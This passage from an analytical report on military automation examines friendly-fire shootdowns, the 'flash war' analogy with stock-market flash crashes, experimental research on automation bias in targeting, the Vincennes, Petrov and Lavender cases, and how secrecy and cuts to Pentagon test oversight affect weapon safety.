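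If communications did fail, the team attributed the failure to overload rather than jamming, because either the link could not carry all the messages or the command post could not keep up with them. The equipment may also have been unable to query the airliner's transponder, since some Russian IFF sets use a different radio band from civilian transponders. Above all, Iran had put its air defences on their highest alert beside a working airport and left the airspace over Tehran open, after rating the risk of misidentifying a departing airliner as low.

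Haste mattered at the end, when the operator believed he was watching a cruise missile and could not reach his commander. A cruise missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the SA-15's range of 12 to 16 kilometres in 40 to 53 seconds, so he had good reason to feel that he could not wait. With five more minutes, he might have reached his commander. But his superiors had had at least 78 minutes, and probably six hours, to find the fault that made him believe he was watching a missile.

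### The USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement whose forces the carrier's jets had attacked a few hours earlier. The two men in the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, the ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

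The crew were under pressure. The Houthis had answered the American strikes with drones and missiles sooner than expected, and commanders had reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Both launches came within about a minute.

Most of the causes were older. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the IFF equipment had failed repeatedly, in several ways, during the voyage, and that the sailors on watch that night did not know it was out of order. Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, had worked badly for weeks and had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. The radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. Its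 crew thought all friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier.

The cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it was directing. The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), cites too little training together, weak cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge the captain firmly enough. It does not mention haste or the faulty equipment. Officials told reporters, however, that the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system these ships share.

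Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators put the most blame on the captain and found his decision wrong given the information available to him. The Navy blacked out much of the investigators' report, so outsiders cannot check how they weighed his choices against the faults in his equipment.

What happened next is hard to blame on speed alone, because people had time to correct the error before it spread to other aircraft but did not do so. At about the time of the launches, a military lawyer with the carrier group noticed that the supposed missile had the markings of a friendly aircraft, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes afterwards.

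Neither investigation quantifies how much haste contributed. In both cases, though, failures of equipment, communication and preparation led the crews to misidentify the aircraft, and the shortage of time made it hard to discover the mistake before firing. The crews felt that urgency because they mistook an airliner and a landing jet for missiles. Nothing would have hit either crew if it had waited another minute. They could not know that, which is why a second source of information, such as a working IFF or a clear line to a commander, is so useful in those seconds.

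Neither weapon chose its own target. An automatic system with the same false data could have fired sooner.

### From the flash crash to a flash war

Beyond single shootdowns, autonomous weapons raise the fear of a "flash war", in which two sides' automatic systems respond to each other so quickly that a minor incident becomes a battle before any leader understands it. The idea comes from flash crashes in the stock market.

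On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares lost nearly a tenth of its value in minutes. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* presents the findings of an investigation by staff of two federal regulators. Traders were already nervous when, at 2.32 that afternoon, a fund manager's program began selling a very large number of E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. The program based its rate of selling on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

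FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45. Sellers who were trading to change their holdings, rather than to pass contracts along within seconds, had sold about 80,000 in total, while buyers of the same kind had bought only about 50,000. At 28 seconds past 2.45, software at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, there were fewer sellers and more buyers, and the price began to recover. The program kept selling until 2.51 while the price rose.

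Regulators then added more halts. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that a rule approved that June stopped trading in a share for five minutes, on every American exchange, if its price had moved by 10 per cent in the previous five. Defense One proposed a military equivalent, "human circuit breakers" who would stop an autonomous system that began to fail. The halt in Chicago, however, was automatic and lasted five seconds, which is too short for anyone to work out what is happening. It worked because it interrupted the programs' reactions to one another and gave buyers a chance to return. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisers thought five seconds might be too short next time if major news broke.

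Rival armies have nobody who can halt both sides at once. Every trade in the contract went through one exchange, so the exchange could stop all the traders together, and none lost by stopping. Each army can halt only its own weapons, and it may lose them if the other side's are still firing. Both would have to stop at about the same moment, relying on an enemy's word, during a fight that neither understands. Exchanges can also cancel bad trades afterwards, and they cancelled thousands after the crash, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship.

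Sharkey compares rival armies, each with its own secret software, to two Amazon booksellers whose programs set prices by simple rules and reacted to each other in April 2011. The price of an out-of-print book about flies rose from about $50 to more than $23 million while nobody was watching. This took about a week, so it is a better example of neglect than of speed.

The comparison with markets depends on how strongly each side's weapons respond to the other's. Suppose each shot causes the other side's systems to fire an average of g shots in return, without a human decision. If g is a half, a single stray shot leads to about two shots in total before the exchange dies out. If g is two, the tenth round of replies contains 1,024 shots. In a market, a trading halt sets the equivalent of g to zero for everyone.

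For most current automatic defences, g is already close to zero. A ship's close-in gun fires at an incoming missile and not at the ship that launched it, so it gives the other side's automatic gun nothing to shoot at. Two fleets armed only with such guns could face each other without starting a flash war. The danger comes from weapons that automatically return fire against launchers, ships or drones, and governments can decide whether to allow these weapons to do so.

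Distance also slows a war more than it slows trading. Traders' orders cross a city in a fraction of a second, but an attack drone at 150 kilometres an hour needs four minutes to fly 10 kilometres. In Sharkey's scenario, set in 2040, a sensor fault starts a battle on Russia's border, and 22 minutes later swarms of tanks are fast approaching Tallinn and other capitals. At 70 kilometres an hour, a good road speed for a tank today, the tanks would have covered about 26 kilometres, roughly an eighth of the way from the border to Tallinn. Aircraft and missiles would be much quicker. If ten rounds of missile fire took 30 seconds each, the exchange would last five minutes.

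The analogy is therefore most convincing for forces that are close together, with fast weapons and permission to return fire automatically, such as two fleets in a narrow strait or two drone swarms over the same front line. A clash between them could end before a minister could be reached. The analogy is weaker for a whole war, because at some point leaders have to send in more forces, and they can refuse.

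### How automation can add time

Some analysts think machines will relieve time pressure more than they increase it. The radar aircraft in the time budget, for example, gives people more minutes by finding the missile earlier. Software can also save time by combining reports that a staff would take an hour to read, or by detecting that a launcher's bearings conflict with every other radar in the country. On this view, the unit that shot down flight 752 needed more automation, namely a program that compared its radar picture with civilian air traffic and raised an alarm.

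Systems that give earlier warning can also produce false alarms, however. Satellites can detect missiles soon after launch, well before radars on the ground can. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were coming. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who received the warning, distrusted the computer and reported the warning as a false alarm. The system had misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket engines. The satellites would have given Soviet leaders extra minutes in a real attack, but Petrov needed some of those minutes to decide whether the warning was real.

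The other argument for automatic defences is that a good one makes it safer to wait. A captain without a close-in gun has to fire at an unidentified contact while it is still several kilometres away, because he will have no later chance. With the gun switched on, he can hold back his longer-range missiles and see what the contact does. If it is a friendly jet on its way to the carrier, it will probably turn aside. Similarly, leaders who expect their defences or their own missiles to survive a first strike may have less reason to attack on an uncertain warning, which improves crisis stability.

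This works only if the captain trusts the gun and the gun can handle whatever arrives. Sharkey recounts that in September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles overwhelmed Saudi air defences and hit two major oil sites. A captain who expects an attack on that scale may feel unable to wait. The gun also has to distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft at very short range, with no time for a person to overrule it.

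There is little experimental evidence on how leaders would behave. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that claims about flash wars rest on scenarios and illustrative games that did not test those claims. CSIS ran its own experiment in early 2023 with 29 people who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They all played the same country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. They did not know that the rival's moves followed a script that kept escalating. One randomly chosen group received an estimate of how much the rival relied on AI, and the other group had to guess.

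The two groups' choices in the opening crisis did not differ significantly. More than 60 per cent of players in each group combined several means of pressure, such as diplomacy and sanctions, and nobody relied on military action alone. Those who had to guess used diplomacy more. CSIS concluded that leaders would look for ways to slow a crisis down and were unlikely to hand all their decisions to an algorithm. RAND, by contrast, had suggested after an earlier wargame that machine speed could cause inadvertent escalation.

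CSIS's result is encouraging about leaders but provides little evidence about speed. With 29 players, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. The organisers varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not how long they had to decide, and the players sat in a room discussing their options, with nobody limited to 56 seconds. The experiment is more relevant to a president considering a response than to a cruiser captain, who may already have fired by the time the president hears of the incident.

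CSIS also argues that software trained on past crises would seldom predict war, because wars are rare. That may be true of software that forecasts the most common outcome. But designers of warning systems usually worry more about missing an attack than about false alarms, and can set a lower threshold for warnings.

*When Speed Kills* (Horowitz, 2019), a study of deterrence, examines the combined effects of faster operations and weaker human control. Speed doesn't always weaken control. A force can use fast software and still make decisions slowly, which gives its people more time to think. It can also use the time saved to assess more targets. If a program cuts the work of assessing a target from 30 minutes to three, an officer can spend the other 27 looking for reasons why the answer might be wrong, or she can approve ten targets in the half-hour that one used to take.

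## Automation bias and the limits of human review

An officer with 27 minutes to spare will find an error in the software's work only if she looks for one, and automation bias makes her less likely to look. Psychologists have studied this bias since the early 1990s, at first in pilots. It is a main reason critics doubt that a person in the loop protects much against a faulty targeting system. But people also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, by rejecting an automated output that is correct or more reliable than their own judgement, so a reviewer is useful only if she can tell which outputs to doubt.

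### What counts as automation bias

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes errors of commission and errors of omission as the two usual forms of automation bias. An error of commission means acting on a wrong prompt despite evidence against it. For example, an operator might fire on a friendly jet because a screen labels it a missile, even though it is flying too slowly to be one. An error of omission means failing to act because no prompt came. A guard might miss a drone in plain view on a camera feed because the software has not drawn a box around it.

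In both examples the person could have known better. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) makes this part of the definition. If a pilot follows a wrong instruction and nothing in the cockpit contradicts it, he has made an error but shown no bias. The paper calls the bias weak when someone does not look at the contrary evidence, and strong when he sees it and follows the machine anyway. Weak automation bias is close to complacency, in which someone monitors a system poorly because he assumes that all is well. A better display may help a complacent operator, but it will help less when the operator has already seen the contrary evidence and decided that the computer must be right.

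Justified trust can lead to the same mistake. If a program identifies 99 aircraft in 100 correctly and the operator identifies 80, she will usually do better by following it, but she will occasionally accept a wrong identification. That error does not prove that she was biased. To judge whether she was, an investigator needs to know how reliable the program was in those conditions, what other information the operator had and how long she had to decide.

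An operator may also skip the check because her superiors told her to, or because they gave her 200 targets to approve in an hour. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) attribute the resulting errors to the organisation, not to the operator's psychology. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use "automation bias" more broadly, to include the Army's policy of teaching Patriot crews to trust their system. The narrower usage is clearer, because warning an operator about her biases will not help if her orders leave no time for a check.

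### The flight-simulator experiments

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that writers on military AI still cite. According to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), it was the first to directly compare how people perform cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

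Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to hold a symbol on a moving target and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew the aid sometimes failed but the gauges and map never did. Over the eight flights, the aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

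When the aid missed an event, the students using it also missed it 41 per cent of the time, while students without an aid missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, although the gauge or map in front of them showed it was wrong. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

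Yet students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. That is a net benefit if all errors are equally serious, as they were in the simulator. At an air-defence console, a few extra errors of commission could outweigh many small improvements, because each such error may mean firing a missile at a friendly aircraft.

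Skitka tested whether a second operator would help by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs did no better, though the second student also had multiplication problems to solve, as a stand-in for a co-pilot's other duties. Adding the word "Verify" to the on-screen instructions did not help either. Explaining both kinds of error to the students beforehand cut errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but had no effect on omissions, perhaps because it is easier to check an instruction than to keep searching for events that nobody has mentioned.

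Professional pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which almost every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators would show a real fire. Afterwards, the pilots said the warning alone was not enough evidence to shut down an engine. In an older study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 75 per cent of pilots with a faulty automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with a paper checklist.

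What people say about machines is therefore weak evidence of what they will do. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants said they distrusted a computer's morals and none described following it blindly, but the pilots would probably have said much the same about their fire warning.

### Why people check reliable machines less

Checking takes effort, and checking a reliable machine almost never turns up an error. If a check takes 30 seconds and the machine is wrong once in ten outputs, an operator finds an error for every five minutes of checking. If the machine is wrong once in 10,000, she needs about 83 hours of checking to find one, and by then her experience has given her plenty of reason to think checking is a waste of time.

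Experiments support this. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita give an example from outside the laboratory. Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tried the company's driver-assistance system in 2016. "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits," he wrote in an email. He had been busy with messages and calls. Within weeks, another driver, who had been watching a film, died in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot.

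People can also make less effort when they share work. Aviation Today compares an operator who has an automated aid to an audience member, who claps less loudly than he would alone. Skills fade as well, so a pilot who seldom flies by hand may do it badly when the automation fails.

The share of cases that end in an uncaught error is the machine's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that the operator misses. Suppose a machine is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and its operator catches nine errors in ten, so that 1 per cent of cases end in an uncaught error. If engineers cut the machine's error rate to 1 per cent, but the operator relaxes and catches only two errors in ten, the combined rate falls only to 0.8 per cent. A commander who assumes the operator is still as alert will expect 0.1 per cent, and may use the system where he would not accept the true rate.

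### How much an alarm is worth

How much an operator should trust an alarm also depends on how rare real threats are. Suppose a classifier flags 99 per cent of hostile aircraft and 1 per cent of harmless ones, and 1 track in 1,000 is hostile. Out of 100,000 tracks, it will flag 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 9 per cent of its 1,098 alarms are real, even though it classifies 99 per cent of all tracks correctly.

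If p is the share of tracks that are hostile, s the share of hostile tracks that the classifier flags and f the share of harmless tracks that it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)). With s at 0.99 and f at 0.01, the answer varies enormously with p:

| Hostile tracks | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 9 among about 41,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
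| 1 in 10 | 92% |

The top row compares the coalition's 41,000 sorties in the invasion of Iraq with the nine ballistic missile attacks that, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Patriots might have had to counter. If each sortie counts as one track, the hypothetical classifier would have produced about 410 false alarms and nine correct ones.

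An operator has to estimate p from the situation, and a crew that expects an attack tonight will treat an alarm as if it came from the bottom row. If the crew is wrong about the attack, it will probably be wrong about the alarm too. The unit that shot down flight 752 was expecting an American counterattack, so a track that seemed to come from the direction of Iraq looked much more like a threat than it would have a week earlier.

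If a second sensor of the same quality, with unrelated faults, also flags the track, the chance that it is hostile rises from 9 to 91 per cent. A person can also provide an independent check, but only if she examines the evidence herself. Suppose an officer recognises nine in ten of the false alarms she studies. About 100 of the 999 false alarms above would get past her if she studied them all, and about 550 if she studied only half and approved the rest unread.

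Frequent false alarms can also lead operators to trust a system too little. An operator who has seen ten false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them all. She will be right about nine times in ten, but she will also dismiss the warning of a real missile.

### Experiments with military decisions

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias in target identification rather than in the cockpit. They asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China, whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.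 Some read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, others that it was still in training.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little are overconfident, and those who know a lot trust it about as much as they should.

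The measurement does not fully support this explanation. Changing a wrong answer on good advice is not an error, so a higher rate of changing answers is not necessarily worse. The people who knew most about AI also changed their answers less often than those Horowitz and Kahn call averse, and the rate alone cannot show that only the averse group was too wary. An appendix gives some evidence on accuracy. Among people who had done badly when practising, those who knew more about AI made better use of its advice, and their accuracy was nearly 70 per cent rather than about 50.

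*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 people online. Participants saw eight grey pictures for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They answered again, and then decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that a mistake could kill children, and the robot's introduction included a warning that it could be wrong.

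When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent of the time online. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The robot's appearance mattered little, as people changed their identification in 65 per cent of disagreements even with a plain machine that displayed its answer as text. People who were unsure of their first identification changed it more often.

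The experiments show that people readily defer when they are unsure, but not that they ignore evidence in front of them. Once the symbol was gone, participants could check the robot's verdict only against their memory, whereas a drone operator can often watch the video again. Participants were also not told how often the robot had been right. Much of their deference may therefore not be automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and they recommend repeating the work with soldiers and police.

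### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which people could find the right answer by comparing the aircraft with a guide, so that they could count errors instead of changes of mind. They also used only advice from an algorithm.

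The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials (20 of 516) and the civilians in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). These percentages include trials with correct advice, where nobody could make this error. For trials with wrong advice alone, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the civilians changed theirs at similar rates for both.

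Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that whatever made the cadets harder to mislead did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

That figure may be misleading. The paper describes the trials as ones in which the algorithm contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, and an algorithm was the adviser in 44 per cent of rounds, which gives about 520 trials, including any in which the algorithm agreed. The number in the paper is almost exactly the same. If the count includes trials in which the algorithm agreed with a right answer, it treats people as rejecting advice when they had no reason to change their answer. There could be many such trials, because the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time in practice. The share of trials in which people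 refused a correction they needed was probably much lower, and it may have differed between the groups. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

The finding on wrong advice is more robust, but it covers only errors of commission. The experiment did not test errors of omission, because no participant worked with an algorithm that failed to raise an alarm when it should have. In Skitka's second experiment, explaining the problem to students reduced commission errors but left omission errors unchanged, so the cadets' advantage may not extend to omissions either.

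The comparison has other weaknesses. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, which took about 12 minutes and earned them a little course credit, and their mistakes harmed no one. The civilians came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used modern AI tools. Kahn and colleagues think military education explains much of the difference but say they cannot prove it. Even so, their study provides direct experimental evidence, from people about to become officers, against the assumption that soldiers will simply do what the software recommends.

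### The Vincennes and Stanislav Petrov

Two incidents from the 1980s are often used to illustrate the dangers and the value of human judgement. In one, in 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Iran. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. The ship fired about four minutes after the airliner appeared on its radar, and shot it down.

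Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call this algorithm aversion because, in their account, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding makes the narrower claim that the system supplied accurate data, and he offers reasons why the crew misread it. The display showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had used similar systems in the Vietnam War, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator of the rate of change, and he recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it.

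Ding also describes a possible mix-up of track numbers. Aegis gave the airliner the number 4474, then may have automatically replaced it with a number from another American ship, the USS Sides. The old number went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the Vincennes's crew asked for an update on 4474, they would have received correct data about the wrong aircraft, which really was descending. Another explanation is that someone read the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude.

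If the label account is right, the crew believed the computer's answer without knowing that it was about a different aircraft, which is nearly the opposite of algorithm aversion. The Navy's investigators and Congress preferred a psychological explanation, "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously bend the evidence to fit it. Later studies put more weight on overloaded operators and awkward displays. These explanations can all be partly true, since a crew that expects an attack is less likely to question a report of a descending aircraft.

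The Navy did not teach its crews to trust Aegis blindly. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita contrast its practice with the Army's. On an Aegis ship, several trained sailors help identify an aircraft, even when the system could do it automatically. Identification on the Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, therefore involved more human judgement than in a Patriot battery, but the crew still shot down an airliner.

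Petrov, by contrast, doubted the automated warning. Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that people have someone like him in mind when they ask for a human in the loop on nuclear weapons. When the satellite system showed five American missiles, Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds. He also knew that the system was new and might have faults, and ground radars showed nothing. He later said that he had not been certain the warning was false.

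Petrov's reasoning was close to the base-rate calculation. An American attack on any given night was extremely unlikely, and an attack with five missiles was less likely still, so even a good warning system would be wrong most times it raised such an alarm. But people remember Petrov because he was right. At Pearl Harbor in 1941, the officer who took the radar operators' call about a large group of aircraft also had a sensible reason to discount the warning. He was expecting American bombers and told the operators not to worry, but the aircraft were Japanese.

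These cases suggest that having a person in the loop does not reliably make a system safer or more dangerous. Petrov had some advantages that the Vincennes's crew lacked. He could compare the satellites' warning with radars that worked differently, he had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like, and he was not under fire. His job was to report an attack, and others would have decided on any reply. The sailors had to interpret numbers from a single system while fighting, and their captain had the authority to fire. An officer with Petrov's temperament aboard the Vincennes might have questioned the report of a descending aircraft, but he would have needed a quick way to check it.

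### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that the army approved the use of Lavender's lists early in the war, although its own checks had found errors in about 10 per cent of cases. They said that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that some spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

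The army rejected this account and said that it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it was lawful to attack. The denial is partly about what to call the software. The main question is how carefully analysts checked each name in practice, and the rules are not evidence of that. The officers' account is more specific, but outsiders cannot check it against the army's records.

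Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect. They argue that the army's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. A commander who allows strikes on people the software rates as probable militants has decided how many mistakes to tolerate, and an analyst who faithfully applies that threshold is not showing automation bias.

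Jovchevski and colleagues accept the reports of very short checks but reject the label "automation bias". They argue that if analysts had no reasonable chance to verify a target, the resulting deaths come from wrongful use of the system. Keating, by contrast, cites Lavender, a false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 and the 2026 strike on a school in Minab as examples of people relying too heavily on AI.

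The accounts conflict over how long analysts had, but in both, commanders bear much of the responsibility. According to +972's sources, commanders knew the error rate and still let analysts approve targets in seconds. In the later account, commanders set the threshold that determined how many people were wrongly listed. Analysts may also have trusted Lavender too much, but more scepticism would have changed little under the procedure +972 describes, because checking that a target is male does not distinguish militants from other men.

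## Secrecy in development, deployment and investigation

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute over Lavender, because the Israeli army keeps the records that would show how carefully analysts checked each name. Armed forces have good reasons for such secrecy, since an enemy who knows how a targeting system works can look for ways to fool it. But secrecy also contributes to accidents and miscalculation. During development, it limits who can test a system and who hears about its faults. Once the system is in service, rivals have to guess what it can do and when it will fire. After an accident, secrecy stops other users from learning what went wrong and makes it hard for the victims to tell a malfunction from an attack.

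### Fewer people to find the faults

A fault that appears on average once in 10,000 hours of use has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing during 1,000 hours of tests. If twenty groups each test the system for 1,000 hours, the chance that at least one of them sees the fault rises to 86 per cent. Other units, firms and allied armies could do this testing, and they would use the system in ways its designers had not thought of. Secrecy prevents many of them from taking part, and may prevent whoever finds the fault from telling the others.

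Secrecy also gives crews less practice. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, argues that a weapon kept completely secret tends to perform badly in action if nobody has used it under realistic conditions.

Carmakers learn about faulty software from customer complaints and lawsuits. Sullivan argues in the newsletter Daily Planet that armed forces largely lack this feedback and that secrecy limits outside scrutiny, so overseers need to constrain the design of military AI from the start.

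Secrecy inside a government can mislead its own analysts. Under compartmentation, people see only the secrets they need for their own work. An essay from the Hoover Institution describes how CIA analysts studying Iraq's weapons sometimes believed that several sources agreed, when all the reports came from one source, who was wrong. Compartmentation had hidden the source's identity from them. Decision-support software that merges data from several secret programmes could cause the same mistake. An operator may think one alarm confirms another, without knowing that both depend on the same sensor.

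It is harder to show that secrecy has caused a later accident. *Secrecy and safety in complex technological systems* (2021), a blog post, suggests that secrecy may have kept NASA from learning enough from a 1988 space shuttle flight before the Columbia accident. On the 1988 flight, which launched a secret satellite, debris damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, and the crew could send only poor, encrypted pictures of the damage to the ground. In 2003, damage from debris destroyed Columbia on its return and killed seven people. Secrecy is at most part of the explanation, because engineers could examine the tiles themselves once the 1988 shuttle had landed.

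Secret projects can also succeed. *Secret Innovation*, by Joseph and Poznansky, points out that small, secretive teams in national security agencies conceived satellites and the internet. But finding the rare conditions in which an invention fails is a different task from making it work, and takes many hours and many kinds of user. The B-2 stealth bomber is a more relevant example for safety. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the reporting rules that grew out of the programme show how a government can oversee a secret weapon without exposing it, and recommends applying the lesson to military AI. Such oversight depends on independent people with the necessary clearances, time and expertise.

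### The Pentagon's test office

In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation does much of that work. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had reached troops without adequate tests. When a programme is secret, the public cannot see how the weapon performs, so the office may be one of the few checks from outside the programme.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. His memorandum, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that hindered the rapid delivery of weapons. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the decision was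 partly a response to the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines the effects of the cut. Its figures add up to 89 authorised civilian posts at the testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Other counts of the office's civilians before the cut range from 82 people to 126 posts. The number of weapons programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, and GAO gives several reasons for the fall.

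A letter from two members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), quotes more of the audit, which found that some staff had to take on programmes in unfamiliar areas. For about two months they could not use the central store of test data because the contractor that managed it had lost its role. They also had less access to the secure rooms required for classified work, which is a particular problem for overseeing secret weapons.

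Much new equipment now reaches the armed forces by a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*).

This is strong evidence of weaker oversight but not yet of more accidents. The cuts affect all weapons, not just autonomous ones, and the armed services still run their own tests. GAO's warning that weapons may reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" is a forecast, and it would be hard to check because fewer testers means fewer records of what is wrong.

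### Closing the public record

On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon's test office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the protests in Congress. Legislators and the public had learned from the reports about weapons that were not ready. In March, for example, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026) reported the office's finding that tests of the Army's Dark Eagle had not produced enough data to judge whether the missile would work in combat.

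The Pentagon called the removal of its weapons test reports a security measure. According to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, officials feared that other countries would use AI to find American weaknesses in the reports. The fear is reasonable, since software can now compare small admissions across thousands of pages that few analysts would have read together. But any rival that wanted the old reports has had years to copy them. POGO, a watchdog group, found the files still on the Pentagon's website in mid-August and has since posted its own copies. It also argues that the removal appears to break the law, which requires an unclassified annual report. Withholding future reports would protect more information than removing old ones, but it would also keep more from legislators.

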